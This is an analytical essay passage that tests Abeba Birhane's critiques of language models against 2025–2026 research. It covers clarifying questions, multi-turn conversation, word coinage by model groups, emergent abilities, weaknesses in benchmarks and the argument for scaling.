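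Other tests gave more favourable results. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, while twelve older models scored under 10%. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's research in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, writes that the company's programming agent Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. How often models ask evidently depends a great deal on the kind of request, and perhaps on what developers have trained for.

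The effect of model size is also unsettled. In contrast to Zhang and colleagues' result, *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports that larger models consistently handled unclear conversations better than smaller ones, though most models asked too few questions as a dialogue went on.

### Losing the thread

Birhane and McGann supported their claim that models lose track of a conversation with a single ChatGPT exchange from April 2023. A year after their paper, Laban and Hayashi (2025) provided much better evidence in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over several turns. The models performed 39% worse on average when the tasks came in pieces, and once a model had made a mistake, it tended not to recover.

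The weakness in multi-turn conversation has lasted, but it looks repairable. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a breakdown between user and model rather than a lack of ability, which is close to what Birhane and McGann would say. But Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, largely removed it by training. They used a model that saw the whole task at once to teach the same model to handle the task in pieces. Without a body or an increase in size, models of 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

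### New words and shared conventions

Birhane and McGann's prediction about new words has held up worst. They wrote that language models can adopt a new word from a prompt but "cannot effectively invent such terms", because the models lack the shared urgency and experience that produce such words.

Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, tested this with 25 recent Korean words whose origins they could trace. For each word, they recreated the online community it came from, without the word, and had four copies of a model talk to each other across twelve episodes. They didn't tell the copies to coin anything. Afterwards, they asked each copy separately whether a name for the situation had emerged, and counted a success if at least two gave the same name.

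In trials with three models, plain conversation produced a shared word in 8–24% of sessions. Adding personalities and the community's style of talk raised this to 38–84%, and a neutral reminder of how Korean forms words raised it to 88–94%. With both aids, GPT-3.5 Turbo never produced a shared word, while commercial models from 2025 and 2026 did so in 65–100% of sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the word Koreans had coined in nearly half of its sessions. Kim and colleagues used only words that the model could not define when given them alone, which makes memory a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

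Recent models can invent words, so "cannot" was too strong, but they may not do it as people do. The groups favoured abbreviations, which made up 32% of their words and 16% of the human ones. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) found that, in English, GPT-4o preferred coinages whose parts fit their meaning, while people were more playful. More relevant to Birhane and McGann's argument, the researchers supplied the community and the occasion for a new word. The low rate of new words in plain conversation is roughly what one would expect if the models could coin words but had no need to.

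Groups of models also settle on shared conventions. In the naming game, randomly paired players each choose a name from a list and earn a reward if they match. The group usually ends up with a single name, even though nobody is in charge. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple rule-following players of the classical version. In one illustrative run, six players who refused to switch overturned a convention held by all 24, after 162 further interactions.

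This is a thin kind of participation, because the rules fix both the list and the reward. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a further doubt about an earlier experiment of this type, arguing that leaked data would produce the same results. A model trained on descriptions of the naming game might play it as the text describes. This objection is weaker against the Korean experiment, which asked for words the models apparently had not learned.

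None of these experiments tests the prediction most closely tied to precariousness. Birhane and McGann reasoned that if models felt any pressure to communicate, they would already be steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about. A researcher could test this by letting models talk without a task and seeing which subjects recur. But a recurring subject might only reflect what was common in the training data or what developers rewarded. To count as a stake in the enactive sense, the subject would have to matter to the model's continued existence, and a researcher could not determine that from a transcript.

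## Emergent abilities, benchmarks and the case for scaling

Birhane has made claims about both linguistic agency and what AI systems can do. She could be right about the first and wrong about the second, because a model with nothing at stake in a conversation might still prove a theorem. For several years she has told reporters, politicians and other researchers that companies exaggerate their systems' abilities, and the results of 2026 are a hard test of some of those statements.

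### What Birhane has said about capability claims

An early target of Birhane's criticism was Galactica, a language model that Meta took down three days after releasing it. She told Jenny Darmody of the news site Silicon Republic that it would write a scientific paper on the health benefits of eating crushed glass. She said of generative systems in general, "All they do is just predict the next word". She also said that if a claim sounds too good to be true, it is, so people have to dig deeper to verify it. Digging deeper is good advice, but assuming that such claims are false would have led someone to dismiss several things that AI systems did in 2026.

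In 2024, Birhane and McGann considered it extravagant to claim that language models understand language, reason about scientific knowledge, surpass human capabilities or show "sparks of AGI". They wrote that the models "mainly memorise patterns in training data". The same year, Birhane told the Associated Press that the industry treats scale as "the holy grail of success". She called the rise in hateful content between the two LAION datasets "very conclusive" evidence that scaling laws "don't really hold up" for training data. That conclusion is too strong for a comparison of two datasets. Scaling laws also predict a model's error, so a rise in hateful captions doesn't contradict them.

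Birhane's most direct comments on AGI arose from a dispute with the European Commission. In May 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a budget conference that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050 and now expected this "already next year". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties requested von der Leyen's sources under freedom of information rules. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the council found she had relied on statements by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. On 10 November, 73 scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes a Commission spokesperson, who replied that the Commission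 was not predicting human-level AI within a year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested.

Birhane was apparently one of the signatories, who numbered more than 200 a week later. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) write "we warn in the letter" when they describe its charge that the executives' claims follow their financial interests. They call talk of AGI and superintelligence unscientific and argue that it does harm. The EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, and data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024.

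By February 2026 she was putting more weight on evidence of benefit. Birhane (2026), in *AI for Good*, complained that governments adopt AI on the strength of "potentials and promises". She also argued that some problems are not technical. Ending hunger takes political will and negotiation, which no model can supply however capable it becomes.

### Sudden abilities and smooth curves

Birhane does not seem to have commented directly on emergent abilities, the most exciting version of the belief in scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Rogers (2023) quoted this definition in a talk in Copenhagen alongside rival ones, including one that calls an ability emergent if the model merely learned it from its training data. Wei and colleagues' definition has larger consequences,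 because if skills can appear without warning as models grow, nobody can infer from today's models what the next ones will be unable to do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the suddenness of emergent abilities came from how researchers scored the answers. Koyejo explained in TWIML AI's *Are Emergent Behaviors in LLMs an Illusion?* (2024) that a nonlinear measure can make steady improvement look abrupt. Their paper won an award at the NeurIPS conference, according to AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

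Suppose a scorer gives credit for an answer only if every token, or word fragment, is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens gets credit with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that each token is right | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
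| 99% | 95% | 82% |

A researcher who looked only at the 20-token answers would see almost no success and then a sudden jump, while one who counted correct tokens would see steady improvement. Wei and colleagues had noticed that all-or-nothing scoring could have this effect. Schaeffer and colleagues showed how much it might explain. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple choice.

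Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) disputes only the suddenness of the abilities, although its headline suggests that they are unreal. A model that gets 95% of tokens right does give the whole answer correctly 77% of the time, and someone who asks for a sum wants every digit right. The smooth curve also helps forecasters only if they know which quantity to track before the jump happens.

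Advocates of scaling have since adopted the argument, which dampened excitement about large models in 2023. Algaba (2026), in *Large Language Models in Science*, a talk on why models improved so much in a year, describes jumps as "just observations of a continuous process". Algaba treats this as a reason to trust the scaling curve, because an ability that grows smoothly should keep growing if the curve holds. The argument therefore gives critics of AGI claims little support.

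### What benchmark scores leave out

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Birhane and McGann dismissed language-model benchmarks in half a sentence as "riddled with various issues", citing other people's work. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe a later review of 445 such benchmarks, published by Bean and colleagues in 2025. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they were measuring, or none at all, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Only 16% of the reviewed studies used statistical methods to compare models, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, so some reported differences may be due to chance.

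Companies also have reasons to game the tests. Branford and Kraft write that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and used the results to advertise its o3 model, though it had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, admitting that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

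Even an honest score on a good test can mislead if people infer too much from it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, give the example of GPQA, a respected set of science questions. Companies and others often use GPQA results to support inflated claims about reasoning. Answering exam questions is some evidence of reasoning, but a model may also have seen similar questions before.

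Training on the test questions inflates a model's score, but a test that has become too easy hides progress, and Algaba complains that most benchmarks are now too easy. These problems therefore don't imply that models are weaker than they look.

A high score on single questions can still overstate how reliably a model handles long tasks. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it finishes five steps without a mistake 86% of the time and twenty steps only 54% of the time. Someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised needs to know its success rate on the whole task.

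Birhane also criticises the field for measuring accuracy and leaving out harm, as when a CLIP model improved on ImageNet while its labels for people got worse. This criticism remains largely true. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) observes that capability tests are still the main standard of progress. One reason is that a chatbot's effect on someone's life is harder to score than a proof, because it depends on the person, the setting and how the conversation develops. Another is that the teachers and clinicians who would recognise these effects often cannot build a benchmark. The project tries to give them a way to do so. Using language models as judges would make such testing cheaper, but it introduces errors.

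### The case for scaling

Some advocates of scaling now say that AGI has arrived. AkitaOnRails' *You're an Idiot if You Believe the Misleading Ads* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying "I think we've achieved AGI". It also quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra but granted that everyone defines AGI differently. Birhane's objection fits these statements well, since both men sell what they are describing and no outsider could test either definition.

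Algaba's case is much stronger because it does not depend on the word. He gives three reasons for recent progress: larger models keep improving as the scaling laws predict, developers have scaled up both reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses while answering, and the resulting skills generalise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked.

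AI systems' results in 2026 support him. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

Critics warn against reading such results too broadly. In June 2026, mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration, which objects to companies using particular mathematical tasks as measures of "general reasoning capacities" (*Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, The Star, 2026). Its supporters do not deny the progress. One of them, the physicist Robbert Dijkgraaf, told Leiden University (2026) that AI is affecting mathematics as fundamentally as almost any discipline. Gebru and Bender (2026), in an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, went further and argued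 that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. However, nobody had settled Erdős's conjecture in the previous 80 years.

The declaration is still right on the narrower point that a proof is excellent evidence that a system can do mathematics, but weaker evidence that it can do other kinds of mental work.

### How much of the progress came from scale

Companies made their models larger while also changing the training methods and adding tools, so the record cannot show what scale alone would have achieved. Even gains from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, may not come from size, because developers also improve the data and the model's design.

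Tools and later training also matter. A program that checks every step of a proof lets a system find its own mistakes, which more web text would not do. Researchers have also trained models to ask for clarification and keep track of a conversation without making the models larger.

So the slogan "scale is all you need" looks false if scale means more text and more parameters. It is more plausible if scale includes the computing power used for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning before a model answers. Algaba describes a "lin-log" relation for this computing power too, meaning that each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points. But under this broader definition, almost anything a rich company does to a model would count as scaling, which makes the slogan hard to refute. The broader definition also weakens one common excuse for careless data collection, since a developer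 can scale up training on mathematics problems without scraping another billion captions.

### Which of Birhane's claims the record affects

The unit distance result counts most directly against the statement that language models "mainly memorise patterns in training data", because no disproof of Erdős's conjecture existed for a model to memorise. Even if the model recombined techniques from its training data, "memorise" is the wrong word for that, just as it is for human mathematicians who build on techniques they have learned. "All they do is just predict the next word" is more defensible as a rough description of how a model produces text, but it doesn't much limit what the text can achieve.

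Birhane told an Irish parliamentary committee that generative AI produces convincing content "without any regard for truth or accuracy". Trinity College Dublin's *Generative AI poses major threat to democracy* reports that her example was a fake video of the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from an election. How far her statement applies depends on whether the output can be checked. A proof checker rejects invalid proofs even if the model that wrote them has no regard for truth, but voters had no similar check for the video, which drew tens of thousands of views before Meta removed it.

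In their letter to von der Leyen, the signatories called inaccurate her statement that AI would "approach" human reasoning in 2026. In mathematics, at least, she was closer to the truth than they were. But their complaint about her sources was fair. Executives who sell AI have a reason to give an early date whether or not they believe it, and if the Commission takes their word for it, it cannot tell when they are wrong.

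Some of her other claims do not depend on the models' mathematical ability. A model that is better at mathematics is no less likely to label a portrait with an insult, and ending hunger still takes politics. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) share her concern about the consequences of the build-up. They consider reckless expansion in the race for AGI a bigger threat than AGI itself.

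Some of Birhane's natural allies think critics should stop relying on calling AI hype. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, argue that AI can depress wages even if it does worse work than the people it competes with, much as cheap furniture took over a market from better furniture. A face-recognition system that worked perfectly would still serve whoever was using it to control people. On this view, critics who base their case on AI not working will have little left to argue once it works.

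This objection is weaker against Birhane than her remarks on next-word prediction suggest, because she demands evidence of benefits from capable systems as well as weak ones. A new AI result in geometry is no reason for a government to think that an AI tutor will help the children who use it. But if a good trial showed that the tutor helped, she would have to accept the result.
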